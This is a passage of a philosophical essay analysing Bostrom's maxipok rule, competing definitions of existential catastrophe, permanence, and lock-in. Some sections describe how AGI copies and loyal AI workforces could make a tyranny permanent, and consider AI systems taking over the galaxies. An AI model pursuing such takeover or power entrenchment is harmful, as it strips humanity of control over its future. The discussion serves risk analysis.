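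But, as his post had pointed out, the bigger problem isn't always the better one to work on. In Strong World Government, extinction would be twenty times as bad as the permanent loss. The loss is certain, though, and the government lowers the chance of extinction by only one percentage point, so the loss outweighs the benefit.

MacAskill and Assadi propose measures that could prevent some of the losses Beckstead described. Major international laws and treaties could include reauthorization clauses, so that they wouldn't remain in force merely because opponents couldn't amend them. A temporary ban on claiming resources in space could keep today's distribution of wealth and power from determining who controls those resources permanently. Such measures might also reduce existential risk, but only that effect would count in their favor under maxipok.

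Modest losses can also accumulate. If each one leaves 95 percent of the value that remained before it, fourteen of them leave about 49 percent. Someone who applied maxipok to each decision separately might accept all fourteen if each made extinction slightly less likely. A follower of maxipok who looked further ahead would see that each loss brought the future closer to the cut-off, and might reject the early ones if more seemed likely. But that person would still care only about the chance of crossing the cut-off, so if no further losses were coming, maxipok would give them no reason to avoid the ones already on offer.

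### When catastrophes differ in value

MacAskill and Assadi's formula is also incomplete, because it gives every existential catastrophe a value of zero. Setting extinction at zero is only a convention, since comparisons of expected value depend on differences. Greaves similarly measures the value of humanity's future as what would be lost if humanity immediately and painlessly went extinct. MacAskill and Assadi measure value relative to a guaranteed catastrophe, and Forethought explains in its summary that an existential catastrophe makes the future roughly as bad as extinction.

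Existential catastrophes would all be equal in value if extinction were the only kind, but the broad definition includes outcomes with very different values. A contented farming society that never advanced might be much better than extinction, while a permanent tyranny over miserable people might be much worse. Greaves describes an existential catastrophe as anything close to as bad as premature extinction, "or worse," which sets no limit on how bad it can be. The broad definition lets maxipok's defenders answer the charge that they ignore permanent tyranny, but they can no longer treat all catastrophes as equal in value.

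To correct the formula, let *L* be the average value of the future if an existential catastrophe occurs. The expected value of the future is then *P* × *K* + (1 − *P*) × *L*. Subtracting the baseline's expected value from the action's and regrouping as before gives

(Px − Pb) × (Kb − Lb) + Px × (Kx − Kb) + (1 − Px) × (Lx − Lb).

The existential impact now uses Kb − Lb instead of Kb, because avoiding a catastrophe gains only the difference in value between a future without one and a future with one. The trajectory impact is unchanged. The new final term measures how much the action improves or worsens the outcome if a catastrophe still occurs. If the action doesn't change how bad a catastrophe would be, Lx equals Lb and this term is zero. The original formula is then correct if all values are measured from that common level.

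The correction doesn't rescue the world government. No catastrophe can occur once it is in place, so the final term is zero, and the catastrophe it prevents is extinction, which is still worth zero. It does affect how much people should sacrifice in other cases. If *L* is the same with and without the action, the largest acceptable loss becomes

(1 − Pb/Px) × (1 − L/Kb).

If an action raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80 to 95 percent and Kb equals 1, the largest acceptable loss is about 16 percent when the catastrophes it prevents would leave a future worth 0. The limit falls to about 14 percent if they would leave a future worth 0.1, and rises to about 32 percent if they would lead to mass suffering worth −1. Maxipok does not distinguish between these cases.

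### Trading one failure for another

Catastrophes that differ in value also allow a different kind of counterexample, in which every bad outcome counts as a failure under maxipok, regardless of how bad it is. Suppose people must choose between two policies. One carries a 20 percent risk of extinction. The other carries no risk of extinction but a 21 percent risk of permanent stagnation, in which people live pleasant lives but the future is worth only 0.3. Under either policy, the future is worth 1 if people avoid the catastrophe.

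Maxipok favors the policy that risks extinction, because it gives an 80 percent chance of an OK outcome, compared with 79 percent for the policy that risks stagnation. But the extinction policy has an expected value of 0.80, while the stagnation policy has an expected value of 0.79 + (0.21 × 0.3) = 0.853. In the corrected formula, with the extinction policy as the baseline, switching policies has an existential impact of −0.01 and no trajectory impact, but replacing extinction with stagnation adds 0.21 × 0.3 = 0.063. The original formula would omit that gain and show a net loss of 0.01.

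The difference is large, since the risk of stagnation could rise to about 28.5 percent before the extinction policy had the higher expected value. The result also holds under a stricter cut-off that excludes a future worth 0.3. If a catastrophe had to destroy more than 90 percent of the future's value, a stagnant society worth 0.09 would still count as one. Risking it would have an expected value of about 0.809, still higher than that of risking extinction.

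Defenders could avoid the original verdict by counting the society worth 0.3 as an OK outcome. Maxipok would then favor the policy that risks stagnation, but it would also treat that society as equal to a future worth more than three times as much. It would rank a policy certain to produce the stagnant society above one with a 99 percent chance of the better future and a 1 percent chance of extinction. The reclassification would only turn this counterexample into a more extreme version of Strong World Government.

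The problem is more serious when one of the failures is worse than extinction, as a permanent tyranny might be. Suppose one policy carries a 10 percent risk of extinction and another a 9 percent risk of a future full of suffering, worth −1. The second policy ranks higher under maxipok, although its expected value is 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the first. If both risks were 10 percent, the policies would rank equally under maxipok.

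How much this matters depends partly on how one weighs suffering against happiness. Greaves notes that people who give very strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to think premature extinction would be bad. They may still regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as catastrophic. For someone with this view, which of the two happens could matter far more than a small change in the chance of avoiding both.

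MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who suffer excruciating pain throughout very long lives. People today can let this happen or create a technology that will either end civilization painlessly before the suffering begins or make the suffering population ten times larger. Neither option can lead to an OK outcome, so maxipok can't be used to choose between them, however likely the painless ending is. If ten times as many sufferers would be ten times as bad, and extinction is worth zero, creating the technology has the higher expected value only when the chance of a painless ending is above 90 percent.

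Maxipok would give an answer here if it had a tie-breaker, such as choosing the less terrible catastrophe when the chances of an OK outcome are equal. The tie-breaker wouldn't apply to the choice between extinction and stagnation, where the chances differ by one percentage point.

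## When a loss counts as permanent

The tyrannies in the examples so far were assumed to be permanent. People living through a real takeover couldn't be certain of that. Even a regime that looked secure might fall in fifty years or in five thousand, and the defenders' reply applies only to regimes that never fall.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, give two examples that show the difficulty. In Example A, a totalitarian regime takes control of Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, leaving no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano makes farming impossible for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counted, the eruption would be the existential catastrophe, even though most of the damage had been done by then. Bostrom's definition handles this case well because it also counts the permanent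 and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, which the takeover had already caused.

In Example B, a totalitarian regime takes control, but there is a slight chance that humanity will someday escape. Bostrom's wording leaves it unclear whether the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe, and either answer has strange results. If it doesn't count, the term leaves out something people should try to avoid for the same reasons they should avoid existential catastrophes. If it does count, and humanity later escapes and recovers, then the loss of potential wasn't permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees, and that the regime takes away most of it but not all.

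Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value." Suppose a good future is worth 1 and a lasting tyranny 0, and humanity has a 90 percent chance of a good future until a takeover cuts that chance to 1 percent. Expected value falls from 0.90 to 0.01, a loss of almost 99 percent, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe whether or not anyone later escapes. If the regime then removes the last chance of escape, expected value falls from 0.01 to 0. They count this as a second existential catastrophe because it destroys the remaining expected value, though that is only about a ninetieth of what the takeover destroyed.

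If humanity escapes instead, expected value rises enormously. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an "existential eucatastrophe," using Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale, and the chance of such an event "existential hope." The origin of life may have been one, if it greatly raised the expected value of Earth's future. A missed eucatastrophe could count as a catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, which compares what happens with the best that could have happened. But if life never arises on a planet where it might have, it seems odd to call the next few billion years a catastrophe.

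Combining this definition with maxipok causes a problem. If the takeover counts as a catastrophe even when humanity later escapes, no history that includes it can be an OK outcome, and maxipok gives nobody a reason to join the resistance. Defenders could count only catastrophes that are still to come, but then the rule would give people a reason to keep the last way out open but no reason to use it. A simpler solution is to judge each history by how it turns out, so that one in which humanity escapes and flourishes is OK.

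### Actual and expected losses

Greaves examines a definition along these lines, on which an existential catastrophe is an event that actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She applies it to *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*, in which a global totalitarian regime has around a 1 percent chance of being overthrown and otherwise lasts until humanity dies out. Nobody can know at the time whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe, but it is about 99 percent likely to be one, so preventing it still reduces existential risk.

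Uncertainty about permanence therefore doesn't defeat the defenders' reply. Following maxipok requires only probabilities, so people can discount a possible tyranny by the chance that it will end in time for a good future. If a dictatorship has a 1 percent chance of ending in time, a 30 percent risk of it counts as a 29.7 percent risk of failure. Maxipok also gives people a reason to help the resistance, because doing so raises the chance of an OK outcome under the dictatorship above 1 percent.

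Greaves points out that this definition can count an everyday act as an existential catastrophe. Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road, which slightly changes who meets whom and which children are later born, and a century later one of those people's descendants sets up a permanent tyranny. Greaves thinks it is a little strange to call the help a catastrophe, but possibly harmless, since nobody could have predicted the tyranny and refusing to help was just as likely to end badly. Requiring the loss to be part of the event itself would exclude the standard examples, because most of the loss from extinction or a permanent tyranny also comes later. Requiring a reasonably predictable connection between event and loss works better, and it leads naturally to a definition based on expected value.

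In its simplest form, that definition counts an event *C* as an existential catastrophe if

EV(now) − EV(if C) > α × [EV(now) − EV(if X)],

where *X* is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity and α is a large fraction. The left side is the expected value lost if *C* happens. The bracket is the expected value lost if humanity goes extinct, so α sets how close to extinction *C* has to come. Taking α as 0.9 and the same figures as before, the takeover with a narrow escape hatch costs 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89. The threshold is 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81, so the takeover qualifies.

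Under the definition based on expected value, the takeover would stop qualifying as an existential catastrophe if the regime's chance of being overthrown reached 9 percent. A regime with a 10 percent chance of falling would not count, although establishing it would destroy almost 89 percent of the future's expected value. Someone applying maxipok with this definition could treat the takeover as acceptable. The definition based on actual value avoids this sudden change, because a 10 percent chance of escape means a 10 percent chance of an OK outcome. Greaves leans toward expected value for defining the term, but maxipok works better if actual value decides which histories are OK.

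### Discovering that a regime is permanent

Any definition based on expected value also has to specify which probabilities to use. In Greaves's *Secret lock-in*, a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only the dictators' inner circle knows this.

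Suppose everyone else later discovers the takeover. Intuitively, the catastrophe happened at the takeover, before they knew about it. A definition based on changes in people's expectations could count the discovery as the catastrophe instead, because people keep hoping after the takeover and despair only after the discovery. It would also miss extinction, which leaves nobody to revise their expectations.

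Greaves therefore compares two ways of supposing that an event happens. *Conditioning* means updating every other belief on the news that the event happened. *Imaging*, in the form she uses, means changing only what the event would cause. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm but doesn't cause one, so conditioning on the fall makes a storm more likely, while imaging on it doesn't.

Suppose that before the discovery, people think there is a 10 percent chance that the regime is permanent. If the future is worth 0 in that case and 1 otherwise, its expected value is 0.9. Conditioning on the discovery of compelling evidence lowers this almost to 0, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe. Imaging on it leaves the expected value at 0.9, because evidence that a regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent. Under imaging, the evidence is most likely misleading. Greaves prefers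 imaging for this reason, though she doubts that counting the discovery as a catastrophe would lead anyone to use resources badly.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean objective probabilities instead. The objective chance that the regime will last forever can be close to 100 percent from the day it takes over, whatever people believe, so the takeover is the catastrophe. Greaves worries that objective chances depend on how finely one describes the world. If the laws of physics are deterministic, a complete physical description gives whatever actually happens a probability of 1. The definition would therefore have to use chances from a less detailed theory, perhaps one about political systems, and it isn't clear which.

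Either approach gives the sensible result that people can't make a tyranny less of a catastrophe by refusing to find out about it.

### What "potential" means

Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe by the loss of potential, and don't mention expected value. Greaves considers three things they might mean.

The reading closest to ordinary speech, that humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible, fails in the case of the narrow escape hatch. The best future still possible after the takeover is one where rebels overthrow the regime and everything then goes well. That may be almost as good as anything possible before, so humanity's potential would hardly have fallen. Taken literally, this reading wouldn't even count extinction as a loss, because a random quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together atom by atom. Excluding such remote possibilities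 means considering how probable each future is as well as how good.

Potential might instead mean the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. Ord considers this reading, but Greaves thinks it assumes away many of the dangers that the definition should cover. A permanent dictatorship, for example, is a catastrophe largely because the people in charge won't do what is best, which would include giving up power.

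On the remaining reading, potential is the expected value of the future, given what people are likely to do. Greaves concludes that a definition based on potential, properly understood, is equivalent in theory to one based on expected value. This doesn't settle whether following maxipok maximizes expected value, since maxipok ranks actions only by how likely they are to avoid a catastrophe.

If potential is expected value, an existential catastrophe doesn't have to be permanent unless the definition separately requires it. In *Short-lived astronomical suffering*, Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who creates more people this century than the expected number from 2200 onward, all of whom live in constant torment. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. If there are enough victims, the loss of expected value is as great as the loss from extinction.

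Greaves thinks it may be reasonable to exclude this case by requiring permanence, as Bostrom does and as Ord intends. The case is unrealistic, and the dangers that concern people in practice would lower the value of the whole future. But "permanent" has two meanings here. The sadist permanently destroys most of the future's value as measured from this century, because nobody can undo the suffering, though the future that remains from 2200 onward is as good as ever. To exclude the case, the definition must also require that, at every later time, a large fraction of the value still to come is lost.

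Requiring a loss to be permanent could exclude the worst thing that ever happened, simply because it ended. Someone who thinks a sadist's victims matter as much as people in the distant future has no reason to treat the victims' suffering as less serious because it ended. For them, permanence is only a useful sign that a loss is large.

### Tyrannies that end

A tyranny that lasts for centuries and then falls is the much more realistic problem. In 2002, Bostrom classed a ten-year Nazi-style Reich as endurable, and by his reasoning a far longer one would be too. He conservatively pictures a billion people alive at any time for the next billion years. If a world tyranny made everyone's life worthless for a thousand of those years, about ten billion people would live and die under it. If humanity then recovered fully, the future would have lost only a millionth of its value.

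Maxipok gives no weight even to that millionth. Suppose the tyranny would certainly end after a thousand years and would lower the risk of extinction by one in ten million. Maxipok favors it, because it raises the chance of an OK outcome. Yet its expected value is negative, because the loss is about ten times the gain. In this case, the original charge that maxipok trades away freedom for tiny gains in the odds of survival is correct. Defenders can't reply that the tyranny is itself an existential catastrophe, because it isn't permanent.

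Replacing maxipok with expected value maximization would help only a little. On these figures, an expected value maximizer would accept the thousand years of tyranny to cut the risk of extinction by slightly more than one in a million. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much weight to give the distant future, and longtermist critics of maxipok face the same difficulty.

Defenders can accept this if they limit what they claim for the rule. Bostrom offers maxipok to people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, which leaves room for other moral considerations, such as rights or duties to people alive today. A defender can say that it is wrong to enslave ten billion people however little this changes the total value of the future. But that objection to the tyranny rests on rights, not on the broad definition of existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks maxipok is the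 whole of morality can't make it. Every totalitarian regime so far has fallen, as *Stable totalitarianism* points out, yet within a single century these regimes made vast numbers of people live in terror. On a strict reading of maxipok, that terror matters only if it changed the odds of an existential catastrophe.

Defenders have a better practical argument that a tyranny people expect to end may not. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity." The leaders of a world government might at first be able to secure their power for only ten years, but in that time they could develop the means to hold it for another twenty, then another forty, and so on.

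Whether this makes the regime permanent depends on how quickly it becomes more secure. If it has a 10 percent chance of losing power in each period, it will eventually fall, but because each period is twice as long as the last, it has about a 35 percent chance of lasting more than ten thousand years. If the chance instead starts at 10 percent and halves with each period, the regime has about an 81 percent chance of never falling.

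On the earlier figures, even a one-in-a-million chance that the tyranny becomes permanent would be as bad, in expectation, as a thousand years of it. A 1 percent chance would be ten thousand times as bad. Followers of maxipok can therefore oppose a dictator as strongly as anyone, but nearly all their opposition comes from the possibility that the dictatorship will be permanent. If they had good evidence that it would collapse after a thousand years and do no lasting damage, they would lose interest in it.

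### How a regime could last

All this matters only if a regime could last for a large part of humanity's future. If none could, maxipok would come much closer to the extinction-only rule.

Dictatorships have tended to fall because of internal resistance, war or succession struggles, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) notes. MacAskill thinks technology could remove each of these threats. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. Constant change in the past doesn't prove that change will continue, especially if its causes disappear.

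The mechanism MacAskill describes in most detail draws on work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A dominant world power trains an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly anything a human mind can, to understand and enforce a constitution. It puts the AGI in control of the military and police, which now consist of AI systems and robots built to obey the same constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so no single accident or attack can destroy them all. As the working systems learn and change, the power reloads a stored copy to check that they still follow their original goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever the US Supreme Court has to interpret the Constitution.

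Such a system could also solve the problem of disloyal followers. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a regime that saves one perfectly loyal AI model and keeps replacing its workforce with new copies of it. Succession might also stop being a problem if rulers could live indefinitely or train an AI to imitate them closely. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

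A regime that could design the minds of new citizens, including AI systems, could make them sincerely support it. It might then need no surveillance or visible oppression, so people looking for signs of a permanent tyranny could miss it.

War and new inventions have also brought down governments. A single world government would have no foreign enemies, and at technological maturity there would be few inventions left to upset the balance of power. Even without a world government, groups that settled space might hold their territory forever if it were easy to defend. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that star systems might be easy to defend because they are extremely far apart, and because defenders could hide behind clouds of dust and threaten to destroy whatever an attacker hoped to seize.

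Distance makes it harder for attackers to aim. 80,000 Hours' *War in space* gives the example of a laser fired at the Milky Way from the Andromeda galaxy. The attackers see their target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could still hit a star, because its path is predictable, but a moving habitat could be anywhere in an enormous region by then.

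Easily defended territory protects free societies as well as tyrannies. If free societies settled some of the stars, a tyrant elsewhere couldn't conquer them. The danger is greatest if one regime already controls Earth when settlement begins, because it could decide who leaves and what they take with them.

None of these mechanisms makes change strictly impossible. MacAskill notes that the rulers in his main examples could change their minds and reform society, but probably never would. He prefers Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, under which a feature of the future is locked in when great uncertainty about it narrows to a much smaller set of likely outcomes. This makes lock-in a matter of degree, just as the escape hatch made permanence a matter of degree. Lock-in can also occur without a fixed form of government, such as when society repeats the same cycle of boom and collapse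 forever.

### Doubts about permanence

Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, doubts that the danger of extreme concentrations of power is comparable to that of extinction, partly because most attempts to shape the distant future fail and their effects tend to fade within years or centuries. AI might let dictators live forever, but new technology has often upset the balance of power, and advanced AI would bring a great deal of new technology at once. Hutchinson is unsure how far to trust an intuition formed in a world without such AI.

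In reply, MacAskill roughly estimated a less than 1 percent chance that an event by 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50 percent chance that something will meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilization. He accepted that the second figure would be lower if it included only predictable effects. That figure also covers much more than permanent tyranny. *Why Orwell would hate AI* put the chance of permanent tyranny at much less than 1 percent, while noting that others had estimated as much as 5 percent.

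Some historical evidence suggests that a political system's effects can last for centuries. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) cites 2016 research finding that Italian cities that governed themselves in the Middle Ages still have more civic capital than those that did not, despite many changes of regime since. Civic capital is roughly a community's habits of trust and cooperation. A bad regime's effects might also outlast the regime. But a thousand years is only a millionth of the billion years in Bostrom's conservative estimate, so this is weak evidence about permanence.

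A regime would have to be extremely secure to count as an existential catastrophe on that timescale. If it had a 0.1 percent chance of falling in each century, it would last 100,000 years on average, which is far longer than any government so far but only a ten-thousandth of the billion years. If humanity recovered fully after the regime fell, the expected loss would be about 0.01 percent of the future's value. To destroy 90 percent of the future's expected value, the regime would have to keep its risk of falling to about two in a hundred million per century. Thorstad points out that humanity can survive for a billion years only if the risk is extraordinarily low in every century, and the same is true of a tyranny.

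An AGI that kept its goals forever might still change its behavior, because what it learned about the world could change what those goals required in practice. The meaning of its concepts could shift too. A constitution that protects "citizens," for example, might have to be applied to kinds of minds that nobody had imagined when it was written. Reloading the original system would reveal some of these changes, but the original would face the same unfamiliar questions. Random choices might also weaken the regime over millions of years, since rational agents sometimes have reason to act at random, for instance so that opponents can't predict them. But these changes help only if they lead to something better, and a tyranny might change into a different tyranny.

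A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* argues that designed and self-modifying minds would make society less stable, because they would amount to faster evolution. Some groups might fix their values forever, but they would lose to groups that could still adapt. This objection is strong where rivals exist, but it doesn't apply to a world government that has eliminated them or to settlers whose territory nobody can take.

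In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson distinguishes two ways values could stop changing. An immortal power could take over the world and prevent any deviation, or long competition could make the most successful values the most common. Hanson says MacAskill's most dramatic predictions concern a takeover. The difference matters for maxipok because people today might be able to prevent a takeover, whereas competition might lead to much the same values whatever they did, even if the result were permanent and terrible.

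Some of these doubts apply to extinction too. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilization before Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If both chances were 50 percent, only a quarter of human extinctions would leave the region empty. If the replacements were likely to be as good as human civilization, preventing extinction would be worth about 75 percent less than it seems. It is unclear whether Bostrom's definition, which concerns the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life," covers a case in which such life disappears and evolves again.

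Preventing extinction this century might also only postpone it. If humanity faced a 1 percent risk in every later century, it would survive for another ten thousand years on average. As Ben Millwood pointed out in reply to Hutchinson, prevention matters enormously for the distant future only if the risk later falls to an extremely low level and stays there. People who expect this usually think humanity will spread through space until no single disaster can reach everyone. But the distances between settlements could also protect each one's values and form of government, including the bad ones.

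## What counts as a drastic loss, and by whose values

A permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe only if it also destroys most of the value the future could have had. Bostrom describes this loss using the words "drastic" and "dismally" but gives no figure for either. Others have proposed widely different figures. They also disagree about what to measure the loss against, which matters more than the percentage.

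### The proposed cut-offs

Bostrom counts a flawed future as a failure if it contains only a small part of the value humanity could otherwise have realized. In Ord's wording, quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, the greater part of humanity's potential is gone and "very little remains." These two conditions suggest different cut-offs, because a 60 percent loss removes the greater part but leaves 40 percent, which is more than "very little."

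Greaves accepts a cut-off of either 90 or 50 percent of expected value, and thinks it is good that the number is somewhat arbitrary, because the concept is vague in the same way. That is a fair defense if the cut-off only defines a label, but it works less well for a rule like maxipok, under which all that matters about an outcome is which side of the cut-off it falls on.

One online forum participant thinks that losing 10 percent of humanity's potential fits Bostrom's word "drastically," while another objects that many longtermists would be delighted to get the remaining 90 percent. A third approach uses no percentages and depends only on whether the future is astronomically good. The suggested threshold, which is deliberately arbitrary, is 10³⁰ units of value, where one unit is a year in the life of someone among the happiest billion people alive in 2020.

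| Proposal | What it measures the future against | What counts as a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | The value humanity could otherwise have realized | Realizing only "a small part" |
| Ord | Humanity's potential | Losing the greater part, so that very little remains |
| Greaves | The expected value of the future | Losing more than 90 percent, or more than 50 |
| Inclusive forum proposal | Humanity's potential | Losing 10 percent or more |
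| Absolute forum proposal | A fixed amount of value | Falling short of 10³⁰ very happy years of life |

Bostrom clearly doesn't mean to include every lasting loss. In "Astronomical Waste," a 2003 paper on delays in settling space, he estimated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. At that rate, a century's delay would reduce the future's value by about a ten-millionth. Even a delay of several million years, which he calls "brief" in 2013, would reduce it by less than 1 percent. His cut-off therefore lies between a loss of 1 percent and a loss of nearly everything, and his writings don't narrow it much further.

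### A happy civilization that stays at home

Suppose Bostrom's most conservative future comes true, with 10¹⁸ years of human life on Earth, and everyone is free and very happy. He estimates that biological humans spread across the reachable universe could live at least 10³⁴ years in total. If value is proportional to the number of happy years, the civilization on Earth realizes one part in ten quadrillion of what was possible. Spreading through the Solar System and supporting a million times as many people would raise this only to one part in ten billion.

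This civilization counts as a catastrophe at every threshold in the table, whether the required loss is 10, 50 or 99.9 percent of the attainable value.

Measuring loss against expected value rarely helps either. Suppose people think humanity has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever settling other galaxies. That future would be so much larger that even this small chance accounts for almost all of the expected value. Anything that permanently ruled it out would eliminate nearly all of that value, even if nobody on Earth noticed a change.

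The forum proposal of an absolute threshold was meant to avoid this kind of result. Its author thinks it is wrong to say that an existential catastrophe has occurred if the future will still be astronomically good, and wants the term to cover the central examples people have in mind. The threshold is very lenient when measured against Bostrom's 10³⁴ years, since humanity could lose 99.99 percent of its potential and still have an OK outcome. Yet the happy civilization on Earth falls short of it by a factor of a trillion. The author accepts this, and lists never leaving the Solar System among the disappointing futures that can count as existential catastrophes.

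Another participant replied that the feeling of wrongness may be misleading, because an astronomically good future could be much closer in value to extinction than to the best available future. The term "existential catastrophe", on this view, is meant to convey how much is at stake. But the same participant saw a reason not to measure everything against the optimum, since the best future according to one moral view may sacrifice much that matters on others.

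Greaves suggests a narrower solution, which is to require an existential catastrophe to be an event in a fairly ordinary sense of the word. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would be a very good event, but never founding one wouldn't be an event, so it needn't be a catastrophe. Something that made settlement much less likely could still be one. This fits the way people talk, but it is hard to combine with maxipok, because applying that rule means sorting whole futures into OK and not OK, including one in which humanity never leaves Earth.

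### What estimates of AI risk include

The same question divides people who estimate the risk from advanced AI. In one scenario, AI systems take over most of the reachable universe and leave humanity alive and comfortable in the Solar System. Some find this fairly likely, because the AI systems would give up very little by sparing people but a lot by sharing the galaxies. Others think it absurd to class this outcome with everyone's violent death. They point out that most people judge the future against what they have now, and nobody now has a galaxy. Defenders of the broad usage answer that this is why the term is useful, because decisions made soon could give away vast resources that hardly anyone is thinking about.

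Two forecasters can therefore agree on the probability of every outcome and still publish different estimates of the risk. Suppose both think there is a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone and leaves nothing of value, a 30 percent chance that it takes control and leaves people comfortable in the Solar System, and a 60 percent chance that people stay in charge and the future goes well. A forecaster who counts only extinction will report a risk of 10 percent, while one who counts any permanent loss of human control, whether or not people survive, will report 40 percent.

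The risk of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense could be either of these or something in between. His "humanity" can include AI systems, so confining humans to the Solar System would not necessarily meet his definition, although some participants say it clearly does. If AI systems filled the galaxies with flourishing minds, the potential of Earth-originating life would not have been lost. If the forecasters expected this outcome in half of the takeovers that people survive, their figure for existential catastrophe would be 25 percent.

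*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) separates extinction, which leaves no one alive, from a permanent loss of agency, which leaves people unable to shape their future. It warns that an estimate without a clear endpoint can hide such differences.

Usage is no more settled in academic work. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of what might cause extinction, gives Bostrom's broad definition but limits its discussion of existential risk to scenarios involving extinction. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, complain that journalists repeatedly report Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential catastrophe as the chance that humanity will die out. To be consistent, anyone who relies on the broad definition to defend maxipok against critics also has to use it when estimating the risks, which means including outcomes such as permanent tyranny.

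### A free society that stops

Bostrom's scheme also counts some freely chosen futures as existential catastrophes. His category of permanent stagnation covers any future in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, even if no one is oppressed or regrets the outcome. For example, the citizens of a peaceful, democratic world might decide that they have enough technology, and every later generation might debate the question again and agree. Even if they lived well for a billion years, until the Sun made Earth uninhabitable, Bostrom's classification would put their future in the same broad category as a nuclear war that kills everyone next year.

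Technological maturity requires having the relevant capabilities available, but Bostrom explains in a note that a civilization needn't use them. A civilization that preferred to farm would already count as mature if it could quickly develop advanced technology whenever it wished. It would not be stagnant, though it might still be a flawed realization if its restraint left most of the attainable value unrealized. Bostrom's examples of flawed realization include futures that fail to put mature technology to good use.

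The other detail is an ambiguity in his wording. He usually describes an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's potential, but in one place he writes of life's permanent and drastic "failure" to realize it. A society that is free to change its mind every year but never does has failed to realize its potential without destroying it. The second wording fits the class of permanent stagnation, which covers any humanity that "never reaches" maturity. It also fits the most workable version of maxipok, in which we judge each history by how it turns out.

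*Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* gives a reason to take the loss seriously. Humanity confined to Earth will die out much sooner than it would if it settled other star systems, and most of the lost value comes from that early end. On this view, permanent stagnation of this sort is a form of premature extinction, even though the extinction comes long afterward. The citizens of the contented democracy are choosing an end for their distant descendants that those descendants could have escaped. This explains why someone might regret their choice, but it doesn't make the choice unfree, since each generation in the example could have reversed it.

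Bostrom doubts that such a society would last, because he expects a civilization eventually either to advance toward maturity or to collapse. He compares humanity to a rocket in midair. It could rest safely on the launch pad or in space, but it can't hover, and burning less fuel to stay up a little longer only ensures that it crashes. This argument is about how likely chosen stagnation is, and it doesn't settle how people should regard the choice if they could make it last.

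This matters because the defense of maxipok appeals to freedom. Suppose the democratic world has voted to stop development, and there is only a 5 percent chance that later generations will resume it. A group of technologists could seize power, force development to continue for two centuries and then step down. They have a 60 percent chance of bringing about a good, technologically mature future and a 40 percent chance of causing extinction or permanent tyranny. Even if every voter who chose to stop were well informed, maxipok would favor the coup, because it raises the chance of an OK outcome from at most 5 percent to 60 percent.

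The original objection was that maxipok trades freedom for survival, but in this case the broad definition makes it trade both freedom and safety for growth. The coup would be wrong under the extinction-only rule, provided the stagnant society was likely to last and its eventual end on a dying Earth did not count as a failure to survive. A defender who says the broad definition protects liberty therefore has to accept that it does so only when liberty leads to growth.

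Bostrom partly answers this by saying that "it is on no account a conceptual truth" that existential catastrophes are bad. One might be beneficial, for example, if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain. He also allows that some premature extinctions may be relatively benign on some theories of value. Someone could therefore agree that the contented democracy is an existential catastrophe but deny that it is a bad outcome. But maxipok makes no exception for existential catastrophes that aren't bad. Whenever one isn't, following the rule means working to prevent something that nobody had good reason to prevent.

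### Values inside the definition

Flawed realization raises a more general difficulty, because nobody can identify it without deciding what makes a future good. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, argued that no fact can settle disputes about what humanity's "potential" is. A transhumanist, who hopes people will use technology to move beyond human biology, might take it to mean ever greater intelligence and productivity. An anarcho-primitivist might say humanity will fulfill its potential only by returning to hunting and gathering. Others would measure progress by happiness, as Bhutan does, rather than economic output.

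Suppose a religious movement sets up a world government that nobody can overthrow and that enforces its faith forever. Critics would call this a flawed realization, while believers would see it as fulfilling humanity's potential and could call a permanently secular, liberal world the existential catastrophe. Both sides could sincerely follow maxipok and work against each other. Defenders who say the rule already condemns permanent tyranny rely on a value judgment that the definition of existential catastrophe doesn't supply.

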